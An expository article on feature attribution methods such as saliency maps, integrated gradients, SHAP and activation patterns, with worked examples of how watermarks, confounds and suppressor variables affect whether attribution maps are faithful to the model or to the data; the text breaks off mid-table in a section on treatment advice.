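# Faithfulness of saliency maps and integrated gradients when inputs contain artifacts

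## Saliency maps, integrated gradients and the kinds of input artifact

A feature attribution method scores each part of a single input by how much it mattered to a trained model's prediction. For an image classifier, the parts, or features, are pixels, and users normally see the scores as a heatmap called a saliency map. Gradient saliency and integrated gradients, two of the best-known methods, both use derivatives of the model's output, so anyone who can run and differentiate the model can produce a map without retraining it.

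An artifact is a part of the input that comes from how the data was collected or processed, such as a watermark, a hospital's tag on an X-ray, or sensor noise. Artifacts cast doubt on a common reading of saliency and integrated gradients maps, that a bright patch holds information about the answer.

### What people want the maps for

One reason is debugging. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and got 94% of unseen posts right. Their explanations of its predictions put weight on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class, so a model can score well on this dataset by using the word but will lose that advantage on text from anywhere else. A model's reliance on an association that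 fails when conditions change is called a shortcut. In a famous image case involving horses and cars, recounted by Clark, Oliveira and colleagues in *Feature salience* (2026), Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) found that a heatmap highlighted a photographer's watermark, which appeared more often in one class than in the other, and credited the method with exposing the model's reliance on it.

Doctors could also use the maps to decide whether to trust a network. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. They found that the scores were concentrated on a few pixels that looked like lesions, positive around the rim of each lesion and negative inside it. They suggested that retina specialists could use such maps to build trust in the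 network and to decide borderline grades. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a similar example from mammography. They write that a radiologist will probably trust a diagnosis if the map highlights tissue she had already judged cancerous, but may reject the whole model if it highlights tissue she knows is unrelated to cancer.

Attribution could also help with scientific discovery. If a disease depends on an interaction among several genes that nobody has connected with it, a model might detect the interaction where a classical statistical test would miss it, and attribution might then identify the genes. Sundararajan and his co-authors tried a modest version of this on a network that classifies questions by the type of answer they require. Integrated gradients revealed a usable new rule, that questions containing "total number" require a numeric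 answer, and a spurious one, that the name "charles" indicates a yes/no question.

All of these uses depend on the assumption that the features a method highlights have a real statistical relationship to the target, the quantity the model is supposed to predict. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) states this assumption explicitly.

### Three formulas and a worked example

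Gradient saliency starts from linear models. If a model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network has no such fixed weights, but Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, pointed out that close to any particular image the network behaves approximately like a linear model whose weights are the derivatives of the output. Writing f for the model's output (say, its score for "dog") and xᵢ for the i-th feature of the input x, the gradient saliency of feature i is

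|∂f(x)/∂xᵢ|

For a colour image, a saliency map scores each pixel by the largest of the values for its red, green and blue channels. A high score means that a tiny change to the pixel would change the output a lot.

Gradient times input keeps the sign of the derivative and multiplies it by the feature's value:

xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

In a linear model this product is exactly the amount that the feature adds to the output.

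Integrated gradients, or IG, needs one more ingredient, a baseline x′. This is a reference input that stands for the absence of any signal, often a black image. The method draws a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along that line, and multiplies the average by the difference between input and baseline:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

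Here α runs from 0 (at the baseline) to 1 (at the input). In practice, a computer approximates the integral by averaging over points on the line. Sundararajan et al. found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to get within 5% of the exact value.

The function f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ has the output 2·3 − 4 = 2 at the input x = (3, 4). Its derivatives are 2 and −1 everywhere, so gradient saliency gives x₁ a score of 2 and x₂ a score of 1. Gradient times input gives 3·2 = 6 and 4·(−1) = −4. IG averages the gradient over the points (3α, 4α) on the line from the baseline (0, 0) to the input. The gradient is constant, so its average is (2, −1), and multiplying by the differences 3 and 4 again gives 6 and −4.

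| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| IG, baseline (0, 0) | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| IG, baseline (3, 0) | 0 | −4 | −4 |

It is no accident that the two middle rows agree. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that gradient times input and IG with a zero baseline coincide whenever the model is linear. (In deep networks they come apart, partly because the output can flatten out near the input and leave an important feature with almost no gradient.)

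Even in a linear model, gradient saliency measures how sensitive the output is to each input rather than how much each input contributes to it. Ancona and his co-authors illustrate this with a formula for future capital, 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. Someone who puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second will end up with $115,000. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar would earn more in the second investment. But $105,000 of the total comes from the first investment and only $10,000 from the second, and these are the values that gradient times input gives.

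### Completeness and the choice of baseline

The last column of the table shows that the IG scores sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. With the zero baseline, that is 2 − 0 = 2. Completeness also holds for deep networks, because integrating the output's rate of change along the line from x′ to x gives the total change in output. At each point on the line, that rate is the sum, over all features, of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the feature's gradient.

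Completeness lets a user read IG scores in the units of the model's output f, so a score of 6 means six units of f. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), this gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning. But completeness constrains only the sum of the scores, and scores of 10 and −8 add up to 2 just as 6 and −4 do. The formula also uses the model's output and doesn't include the true answer.

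The choice of baseline affects the scores. In the bottom row of the table, the baseline is (3, 0), which already has the input's value of x₁, so the score of x₁ drops to zero although the model and the input have not changed. Sundararajan and his co-authors recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives a model output near zero: a black image for object recognition, an all-zero vector for text. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists other common choices, including the average input, random examples from the training data and a blurred copy of the image. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) notes that if black has the value 0, a map that multiplies by the input can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognises the ball correctly. IG with a black baseline has the same limitation, so it cannot highlight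 a black watermark, whereas a white watermark differs from that baseline by the largest possible amount.

Four other methods often come up alongside these. SmoothGrad, from Smilkov and colleagues, averages the gradient maps of many copies of the input, each with random noise added. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which splits the output score among the neurons of the layer below and repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels, keeping the total constant. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which scores a feature by how much the expected prediction changes once the feature's value is known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. LIME, the method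 behind the newsgroup example, randomly switches off parts of the input and fits a small linear model to the resulting predictions, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original.

### What a watermark can be

Clark and his co-authors built a dataset of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs for training a network to tell the two animals apart. Some of the photographs carry a translucent watermark near the top. The watermark is always the same, but its statistical relation to the animals can change completely depending on which photographs carry it.

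A feature is informative if it is statistically associated with the target, alone or together with other features. It is informative on its own if knowing only that feature improves a guess about the target.

In one version of the dataset, the watermark appears on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. A person who ignores the animal and answers "dog" when there is a watermark and "cat" when there is none will be right four times out of five. A missing watermark is also evidence, so this region of the picture is informative even when it is blank. The researchers added the watermarks themselves, but in naturally collected data such an association would usually come from a common cause. For example, one website might supply mostly dog pictures and stamp everything it publishes. The source of a picture then influences both which animal it shows and whether it has a watermark, but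 neither of these influences the other. A feature associated with the target only through such a common cause is a confound.

A confound in the data becomes a shortcut when a model relies on it, and showing that a given model does so takes a test. Clark and colleagues tested networks trained on the confounded set with new pictures. When these had the same 80/20 split, the networks ranked a random dog picture above a random cat picture 92% of the time. When the watermark was equally common on both animals, the figure fell to 79%.

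If the watermark instead appears on half of the dogs and half of the cats, its presence carries no information about the animal. Detecting it can still help a model classify the image, because a translucent mark that crosses a dog's ear blends with the fur. A brightness of 0.7 on the ear could mean pale fur, or darker fur at 0.5 with 0.2 of watermark on top. Nearby background pixels, where the mark covers no animal, show whether the mark is present, so a model can use them to work out the true colour of the ear. The animal and the watermark both influence the ear pixel, but neither influences the other and they have no common cause. The background pixels therefore act as a suppressor, which is a feature that is independent of the target but helps prediction because the model can use it to subtract noise from another feature. An accurate linear model will generally give such a feature a nonzero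 weight.

Suppressors also occur outside image data. Haufe and colleagues give a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure varies with age. A good model then needs the patient's age to judge whether a reading is high, even though age alone does not predict the disease.

The same half-and-half watermark can also be balanced noise. If it always lands on empty sky, it distorts only pixels that have no bearing on the animal, so a model has nothing to clean up. Counting how many cats and dogs carry the mark therefore cannot separate a suppressor from balanced noise, because the difference depends on what the watermark covers.

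Finally, the watermark may be absent from every training picture and appear only when someone uses the finished model. The network's filters will still respond to its edges as they do to any others, and the output may shift in a way the training data neither encouraged nor corrected.

When a saliency map highlights a watermark, the remedy depends on which kind of artifact the watermark is. A confound calls for better data or a different model. Removing a suppressor can make a good model worse. If the watermark is balanced noise, there may be nothing to fix, and if it is new at test time, it points to a problem with the incoming images.

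### Two meanings of "faithful"

Researchers usually want an attribution to be "faithful", and they use the word in two senses.

An attribution is faithful to the model if it correctly describes how the model's output depends on its inputs. Ribeiro et al. use the term in this sense when they require an explanation to be "locally faithful", meaning that it matches the model's behaviour near the input. Checking this requires only the model. For f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂, a method that gave x₂ no importance would be unfaithful to the model, whatever x₂ measures.

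An attribution is faithful to the data if it gives importance only to informative features. Judging this requires knowing how the features and the target vary together in the world, not just the formula for f. Haufe et al. use a strict version called the statistical association property, which requires every feature a method marks as important to be associated with the target on its own. Suppose x₂ is a background pixel that records only the half-and-half watermark, and the model subtracts it to clean up an ear pixel x₁. The IG score of −4 for x₂ is then faithful to the model but violates the statistical association property.

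An attribution method can also give importance to a feature the model never receives. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. They then computed two variants of SHAP. The variant that breaks the correlations between features gave body mass index no importance, as expected. The variant that respects those correlations gave it some, because body mass index is correlated with features the model does use.

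Chen and colleagues showed a use for each variant. For loan applicants, they ranked the features behind a model's predicted risk of default and set the top-ranked ones to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster under the ranking that was true to the model, so that ranking is more useful to an applicant who needs to lower the risk predicted by this particular bank's model. For biology, they took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The variant that was true to the data recovered more of the 40, because it spread credit across correlated genes when the fitted model relied on only a few of them. Chen and colleagues concluded that the right choice depends on the application, whereas Haufe and colleagues hold that debugging, discovery and the other usual purposes all require the statistical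 association property.

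## Why an accurate linear model puts weight on an uninformative input

People often read the weights of a linear model as an explanation in themselves, but the weights that predict best can fall on an input that has no relation to the target. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two sensors. The first picks up a brain signal z mixed with interference η, such as the heartbeat. The second picks up only the interference:

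x₁ = z + η

x₂ = η

Subtracting the second reading from the first removes the noise and leaves only the signal, x₁ − x₂ = z. The best weights are therefore (1, −1). They are equal in size even though the second sensor is a pure suppressor that records none of the brain signal.

IG has the same problem. If the signal is 1 and the heartbeat is 10, the sensors read 11 and 10, and IG with a zero baseline gives them scores of 11 and −10. The scores add up to 1, as completeness requires, but most of what a user sees in the map is heartbeat. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt et al., 2017) describes the general mechanism for methods that multiply weights by inputs. Each score contains some of the signal and some of the noise, which the paper terms the distractor. The noise cancels when the model adds the scores, but a map shows each score separately.

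### Deriving the optimal weights

Two real sensors rarely record exactly the same noise. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, therefore study a more general model, in which the target z is +1 or −1 with equal probability and

x₁ = z + η₁

x₂ = η₂

The two noise terms are Gaussian with mean zero, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and correlation c. As before, x₂ is independent of the target.

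The optimal weights follow from asking how much of the noise in x₁ can be predicted from x₂. The best prediction of η₁ is a multiple of x₂, and the multiplier is the covariance of the two noise terms divided by the variance of x₂:

c s₁s₂ / s₂² = c s₁/s₂

Subtracting this prediction from x₁ gives

x₁ − (c s₁/s₂) x₂ = z + r

where r is the leftover noise, with variance s₁²(1 − c²). Because the noise is Gaussian, r is independent of x₂, so x₂ is of no further use after the subtraction. The best possible classifier just checks whether the difference is positive or negative, and its weights are proportional to (1, −c s₁/s₂). Wilming and colleagues reach the same weights by multiplying the inverse of the noise covariance matrix by the difference between the class means.

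With s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the ratio c s₁/s₂ is about 1.012. Scaled to unit length, the weights are

w = (0.703, −0.711)

so the suppressor slightly outranks the only feature that carries any signal. The model has a good reason to use it. A classifier that sees only x₁ has noise of variance 0.8 and is right 87% of the time. The subtraction cuts the variance to 0.288 and raises accuracy to 97%. A classifier that sees only x₂ can do no better than a coin flip.

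The weight on the suppressor depends on the correlation, and it can be substantial even when the suppressor barely helps:

| Correlation c | Weight of x₂ relative to x₁ | Accuracy with both features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 86.8% |
| 0.2 | −0.25 | 87.3% |
| 0.5 | −0.63 | 90.2% |
| 0.8 | −1.01 | 96.9% |

At a correlation of 0.2, the model gives x₂ a quarter as much weight as x₁, which improves accuracy by half a percentage point. The weight on x₂ is zero when the correlation is zero, because there is no shared noise to subtract.

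A suppressor that records the noise faintly needs a large weight, because the model has to scale it up to cancel the noise. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues chose a covariance for which the optimal weights are proportional to (1, 2), so the uninformative channel gets twice the weight of the informative one. In their sample, the first channel had a correlation of 0.83 with the class label and the second had 0.04, while the weighted sum reached 0.92. Both weights are positive here because the two noise terms are negatively correlated. The sign of a weight therefore doesn't show whether a feature goes up or down with the target.

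Penalizing large or numerous weights can bring a model's weights closer to the true layout of the signal without removing the suppressor. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated datasets, each with 64 channels on an 8 × 8 grid. The signal appeared in the upper and lower left corners, and a much stronger distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right. The correlation between the weights of logistic regression and the true layout of the signal was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with a penalty that sets many weights to zero, and 0.76 with a penalty on the squared weights. All three models still put large weights on the upper right corner, where there was no signal.

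Another approach is to remove the correlations from the data before training. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, applied five such transformations to the two-feature model of Wilming and colleagues. Four left a nonzero weight on the second feature. The fifth, which replaces each feature with what remains after predicting it from the other, brought the weight to exactly zero, though they note that this will not hold with more features. Even with two features, x₂ is still subtracted from x₁. The new first feature is x₁ − 1.012x₂, so the subtraction happens in the preprocessing, where a map of the model's weights cannot show it.

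### What attribution methods give the suppressor

For the input x = (2, 1), the optimal model f(x) = 0.703x₁ − 0.711x₂ outputs about 0.69. Gradient saliency gives the absolute values of the weights, 0.703 and 0.711, for every input.

For IG, the derivative with respect to xⱼ is wⱼ at every point on the path, so its average is also wⱼ and the definition reduces to

IGⱼ(x) = wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)

With a zero baseline, the scores are 1.406 and −0.711. The suppressor's score is zero only when x₂ happens to equal its baseline value. (Wilming and colleagues print a formula that contains the squares of the input and the baseline. It does not follow from the definition of IG for a linear model, and it violates completeness: for this input its two scores add up to 1.05 instead of 0.69. Their conclusion that IG credits the suppressor is still correct.)

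Because f is already linear, LIME's local linear fit recovers it. Wilming and colleagues cite a proof by Garreau and von Luxburg that LIME's coefficients are approximately proportional to the model's weights when LIME draws the nearby points from a Gaussian distribution. The suppressor therefore still ranks highest.

SHAP with marginal expectations averages over all values of the unknown feature, regardless of the known feature's value. For a linear model, the score is then wⱼ times xⱼ minus its mean, or wⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ]). Both features have mean zero here, so the scores equal those of IG with a zero baseline.

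With conditional expectations, SHAP averages only over values that are plausible given the known feature. The calculation has two steps, one for each order in which the features can become known:

- If x₂ comes first, it changes nothing. The expected output stays at zero, because the amount that the model subtracts for x₂ exactly matches the noise that x₂ predicts in x₁.
- If x₂ comes second, it changes the expected output by w₂ times the difference between x₂ and the value that x₁ had led one to expect. For x₁ = 2 that value is 0.64, so the change is −0.711 × (1 − 0.64) = −0.255.

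The average over the two orders is −0.128. This is much smaller in magnitude than −0.711 but not zero, so even conditional SHAP, which accounts for correlations between features, gives the suppressor importance. If x₂ were 0, IG with a zero baseline would give it no importance, but conditional SHAP would give it 0.228 because zero is lower than expected.

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
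| Gradient saliency | 0.703 | 0.711 |
| IG, baseline (0, 0) | 1.406 | −0.711 |
| LIME (up to a common factor) | 0.703 | −0.711 |
| SHAP, marginal expectations | 1.406 | −0.711 |
| SHAP, conditional expectations | 0.822 | −0.128 |

### Why a map cannot tell a suppressor from a confound

These scores are all calculated correctly. The model does subtract x₂, and the scores represent that subtraction in different ways. However, the same subtraction can be right for very different data.

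The model f(x) = x₁ − x₂ exactly recovers the class z, which is +1 or −1, on each of two image datasets. Both datasets contain Gaussian noise η that is independent of the class.

| | x₁ | x₂ | Role of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | z + η | η | Suppressor |
| Dataset B | 0.25z + η | η − 0.75z | Confound |

In dataset B, suppose that every picture of class −1 comes from a website that stamps its pictures, and that the stamp raises x₂.

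The input (1.5, 0.5) can occur in either dataset. In A it is a picture of class +1 with noise of 0.5, and in B it is a picture of class +1 with noise of 1.25. The model is also the same, so in both cases gradient saliency gives (1, 1) and IG with a zero baseline gives (1.5, −0.5). Any method that computes its scores from the model and the input alone must give the same scores in both cases.

Yet relying on x₂ is a shortcut only in dataset B. If the website in dataset B stops stamping its pictures, x₂ becomes η − 0.75 for both classes. The model then outputs 1 for class +1 and 0.5 for class −1, so it assigns every picture to class +1. In dataset A, removing x₂ would only bring back the noise.

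Kindermans and colleagues explain geometrically why the weights are the same. To cancel the noise, the weight vector has to be perpendicular to the direction in which the noise moves the inputs. Here the noise adds the same amount to both inputs, so the weights must be proportional to (1, −1). The direction of the signal affects only their scale and sign. In an example like this one, the weights are therefore good evidence about the noise but very weak evidence about where the signal is. According to Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, nonzero weights on two channels show only that at least one of them contains the signal.

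### Activation patterns

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues proposed a remedy that brings the data back in. A classifier computes its output from the inputs, which makes it what they call a backward model. They convert it into a forward model, which describes the inputs in terms of the output:

x = a f(x) + ε

The vector a is the activation pattern, and ε is whatever part of the inputs is uncorrelated with the output. Taking the covariance of both sides with f(x) removes ε and leaves

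a = Cov(x, f(x)) / Var(f(x))

The variance only sets the scale, so the pattern of a feature is essentially its covariance with the model's output. For the Gaussian model with c = 0.8, the variance of x₁ is 1.8 (0.8 from the noise and 1 from the class), the variance of x₂ is 0.5, and their covariance is 0.506. The covariances with the output are

x₁: 0.703 × 1.8 − 0.711 × 0.506 = 0.905

x₂: 0.703 × 0.506 − 0.711 × 0.5 = 0

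The zero is exact and does not depend on the numbers chosen. The optimal model subtracts everything in x₁ that x₂ can predict, so its output is uncorrelated with x₂. (Wilming and colleagues print a smaller value for x₁, equivalent to 0.20 here, because they leave out the variance that comes from the class. The zero for x₂ is the same either way.)

Computing the pattern requires data because the formula depends on how the inputs vary together, which the weights alone do not determine. Datasets A and B have the same weights but different patterns. In A the pattern is (1, 0), which correctly assigns zero to the suppressor. In B it is (0.25, −0.75), which correctly shows that both features are associated with the class, x₂ more strongly.

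In the simulations with 64 channels, the patterns had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true layout of the signal, whichever penalty the model used. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues also examined scalp recordings of brain waves from a person resting with closed eyes. A single small electrical source in the brain should produce a smooth, predictable layout across the electrodes. For five rhythms extracted from the recordings, the layout of the best-fitting source had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 with the patterns, but only 0.27 to 0.56 with the weights. The true sources are unknown, but only the patterns are physically plausible.

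Unlike the weights, an activation pattern does not describe how the model uses each input, and it can highlight a feature with a weight of zero. For example, a cruder model with weights (1, 0) ignores x₂, but its pattern would still give x₂ a covariance of 0.506, because x₂ shares noise with x₁ and the model leaves that noise in its output. Any noise that the model fails to remove will show up in the pattern. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues suggest checking the model's accuracy before interpreting its pattern.

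For ordinary least-squares regression, the pattern is provably proportional to the covariance of each input with the target, which a researcher could compute without training a model. The combined model predicts better, but its pattern contains nothing that an analysis of one feature at a time would miss. This equivalence is not exact for models with penalties or other loss functions. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to models that add up a separate curve for each feature, using the covariance of each curve with the output.

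In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) object that one-feature measures miss interactions. For example, if the target is the product of two fair coins that each show +1 or −1, neither coin covaries with the target, but together they determine it. They also argue that we can't tell from data alone, without causal knowledge, what a feature's importance means. In dataset B, for example, x₂ would get the same −0.75 if it measured the length of an animal's ears instead of a website's stamp.

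Their main example is a blood test for diabetes. A patient's glucose reading rises with diabetes, but also with the carbohydrates in a breakfast that the patient was not supposed to eat. Among patients with the same high reading, those who ate a large breakfast are less likely to have diabetes, because the breakfast accounts for the reading. Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP approximates, therefore associate a large breakfast with a lower risk. A user could easily mistake this for a health benefit unless they already know that breakfast affects glucose and not diabetes, which the scores don't show.

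Martin and Haufe's own method uses a causal diagram that the user supplies. When it scores breakfast, it treats the glucose reading as if someone had set it by hand, which breaks the link between the reading and its causes. Breakfast then scores zero, and the help it gives in interpreting the reading is counted towards glucose. In a second simulated example, ordinary Shapley values linked high body mass index to lower diabetes risk, although the association in the data was positive. The causal version restored the positive sign. The method is hard to apply to images because a causal diagram needs variables with a fixed meaning, and the same pixel can show an ear in one photograph and sky in the next.

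### Patterns in deep networks

A deep network consists of many neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and usually sets negative results to zero. Kindermans and colleagues extended activation patterns to deep networks by estimating a pattern for every neuron from training data. Their two methods then work backwards from the output to the pixels, as an ordinary gradient computation does. PatternNet replaces each neuron's weights with its pattern to estimate the signal that the network detected. PatternAttribution replaces them with the weights multiplied by the pattern to produce a heatmap of contributions. For the two sensors at the start of this section, the weights are (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0), so PatternAttribution gives (1, 0), with zero attribution to the suppressor.

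A neuron passes on only positive results, so its weights need to cancel only the noise present when it is active. Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimate one pattern for inputs that activate the neuron and another for inputs that do not.

Kindermans and colleagues tested the approach on VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. In the first test, they subtracted the estimated signal from each neuron's input and measured how well the remainder could still predict the neuron's output. The better the estimate, the less the remainder should predict. Beyond the first layer, signals estimated from the weights did hardly better than random directions, while the learned patterns did much better. This is good evidence that the weights of a deep network, like those of a linear model, largely serve to cancel noise. It is weaker evidence for the methods, because the researchers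 had derived the patterns to do well on this measure.

The second test replaced patches of an image with their average colour, starting with those a heatmap ranked highest, and measured how fast the network lost confidence in its original answer. Confidence fell fastest, by a large margin, with the version that used separate patterns. The plain linear pattern, the direct counterpart of the one that works so well for linear models, did worse than heatmaps based on the weights and beat only a random order. A map can also score well on this kind of test by highlighting suppressors, so a fast drop in confidence does not show that the highlighted patches are informative.

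Treating neurons one at a time can give a suppressor a nonzero score even in a purely linear network. Suppose a network splits the subtraction x₁ − x₂ over two layers. The first layer computes h₁ = x₁ − ½x₂ and h₂ = x₂, and the second computes h₁ − ½h₂. Because h₁ removes only half of the noise, it is still correlated with x₂. If the signal and the noise both have variance 1, the pattern of h₁ is (1.2, 0.4). Multiplying by its weights, (1, −½), gives scores of 1.2 and −0.2. The second layer correctly gives h₂ no importance, so these are also PatternAttribution's final scores. The suppressor x₂ therefore scores −0.2, although it would score zero in a single-layer model that computes the same function.

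A trained network can spread a subtraction across many layers. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, note that PatternNet and PatternAttribution have performed poorly on nonlinear benchmarks with suppressors. Their alternative, PatternLocal, fits one linear model around the input and converts its weights into a pattern, instead of going through the network neuron by neuron.

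## Whether importance on an uninformative input is an error

In the two-sensor example, the best model is x₁ − x₂, so gradient saliency and IG give the second sensor about as much importance as the first. x₂ on its own has no relation to the target, and researchers disagree about whether that makes the map wrong.

### The two positions

Haufe and colleagues judge maps by how people use them. If a user thinks a bright patch holds information about the answer and it holds none, the map has misled them, even if its formula is correct. They also complain that methods such as LIME were introduced without defining which features should be highlighted. The algorithm itself then defines importance, so it can never be wrong. The statistical association property adds a condition that the algorithm can fail.

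They also question whether a model "uses" a suppressor. The output x₁ − x₂ equals z, so it is independent of the heartbeat that the second sensor records. A cruder model that relied on x₁ alone would have a cleaner map, with no importance on the heartbeat sensor, even though the heartbeat would affect its output.

The opposing view is that attribution describes a function, and this function depends on x₂. When the sensors read 11 and 10, the output is 1. If the second sensor comes loose and reads 0, the output rises to 11. An engineer whose map showed no importance for x₂ would have had no warning of this. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend a version of this view for SHAP, using the theory of causality to argue for marginal expectations over conditional ones. Chen and colleagues think the choice depends on the application,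 but they call being true to the model the best choice for most uses of explainable AI.

No algorithm can satisfy both the statistical association property and sensitivity, a condition that IG was designed to meet. Sensitivity says that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. The input (11, 10) and the baseline (11, 0) differ only in x₂, and the outputs are 1 and 11. Sensitivity therefore requires a nonzero score for x₂, which the statistical association property forbids.

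A map of the model can also reveal faults unrelated to the data. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, applied IG to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target such as a protein. Several carbon atoms in one molecule got the same score, 0.0043, although they had different neighbours. The network had too few layers to tell these atoms apart. It still predicted well, so its accuracy had not revealed the problem.

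Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, list the idea that explanation methods can be wrong among the field's misconceptions. An explanation has to be simpler than the model, so each method describes one aspect and leaves out others. They also insist that whoever proposes a method should state its purpose and whether it is meant to explain the model's prediction or the target itself. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) likewise holds that these tools explain the model by default, not the world. Haufe and colleagues concede that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, and that a developer needs this information to prune unused inputs. The remaining dispute is over how many of the usual purposes such a map can serve.

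### Predicting the output and finding shortcuts

A map must be faithful to the model to predict how changing an input will change the output. The weights (1, −1) correctly predict that raising x₂ alone by 1 will lower the output by 1, while the activation pattern (1, 0) would suggest no change.

However, a change in the world can move several inputs at once. A stronger heartbeat raises both readings equally and leaves the output unchanged. The weights still give the right answer, 1 − 1 = 0, if the user knows that the two readings move together, which the map doesn't show. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, prove that IG gives zero to any feature that has no effect on the function along the path, but a feature that does have an effect can also score zero, because positive and negative derivatives can cancel.

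Finding a shortcut requires both kinds of faithfulness, because the model must depend on the feature and the feature must be associated with the target. A map that is faithful only to the model will also highlight suppressors, which Clark and colleagues advise against "correcting". Conversely, an activation pattern can wrongly highlight a website's stamp that the model ignores.

Haufe and colleagues infer that a method must have the statistical association property before it can find confounds. They are right that a confound must be associated with the target, but the user can find evidence of that association outside the map. Someone who recognises a highlighted watermark can easily count how often it appears in each class. This is much harder for faint noise spread over thousands of pixels, where the user may not know what to count.

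Suppressors can also be harmful. The subtraction works only as long as the noise in the two features stays correlated. If that correlation vanished, the two-feature classifier's accuracy would fall from 97% to 81%, below the 87% it could get by ignoring x₂. A hospital about to replace its scanners therefore has good reason to want the map to show the suppressor.

The same ambiguity arises in checks for discrimination. Suppose a hiring test gives one group five extra points for reasons unrelated to the job, the groups are otherwise equal, and a model subtracts those five points. A map faithful to this model will show group membership as important. Haufe and colleagues point out that a weight on a protected attribute may remove the attribute's influence, as it does here.

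Raskutti and colleagues classify fairness criteria by the sense in which each requires group membership to be irrelevant. Demographic parity requires predictions to be statistically independent of group membership, and the hiring model satisfies it. Their version of individual fairness requires the prediction to stay the same when only the group attribute changes, and the model violates it. If the group input were deleted, the model would satisfy individual fairness but violate demographic parity. The map is good evidence about whether the model meets their individual fairness criterion, but no evidence about whether it meets demographic parity.

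### Discovery and advice

A scientist who wants to learn about the world needs a map that is faithful to the data, but an input can be informative in several senses. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) give the example of a doctor who has measurements of several biomarkers and may ask which are associated with the disease, whether one adds anything to all the others, or whether a particular group of them could replace it. They argue that no score can answer more than one of these questions.

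The first two questions have different answers for several of the features discussed so far:

| Feature | Associated with the target on its own | Adds information to the other feature |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressor | No | Yes |
| Website's stamp (dataset B) | Yes | Yes |
| One of two coins whose product is the target | No | Yes |
| Exact duplicate of an informative feature | Yes | No |

If the question is what a measurement adds to the others, importance on a suppressor is the correct answer.

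The suppressor and the coin have the same answers in both columns, although a scientist would probably regard the suppressor as a nuisance and the coin as a discovery. The statistical association property excludes both. This keeps a biologist from investigating noise, but it also rules out any gene that is associated with the outcome only in combination with others. Haufe and colleagues themselves cite interactions among genes as one reason to want explanations of complex models.

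Which explanation is suitable for advice depends on whether the person wants to change the model's decision or the real outcome. A rejected loan applicant wants to change the decision, so the advice should be faithful to the model, as in Chen and colleagues' loan experiment. It should also be something the applicant can act on. Freiesleben and König note that such advice should leave out age, which applicants can't change, but that age does belong in an explanation meant to help someone contest a decision as discriminatory.

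A patient wants the disease to change, not just the model's estimate of it. Haufe and colleagues observe that users tend to assume that changing the estimate also changes the disease. Neither kind of faithfulness supports this assumption. A symptom passes the association test because it is associated with its disease, but treating the symptom may not change the disease.

Haufe and colleagues call association a necessary condition for this purpose too, but an effective treatment can fail it. Imagine a hospital with 100 severe and 100 mild cases, where doctors give a drug mostly to the severe ones:

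| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 20 of 80 die | 10 of 20 die |
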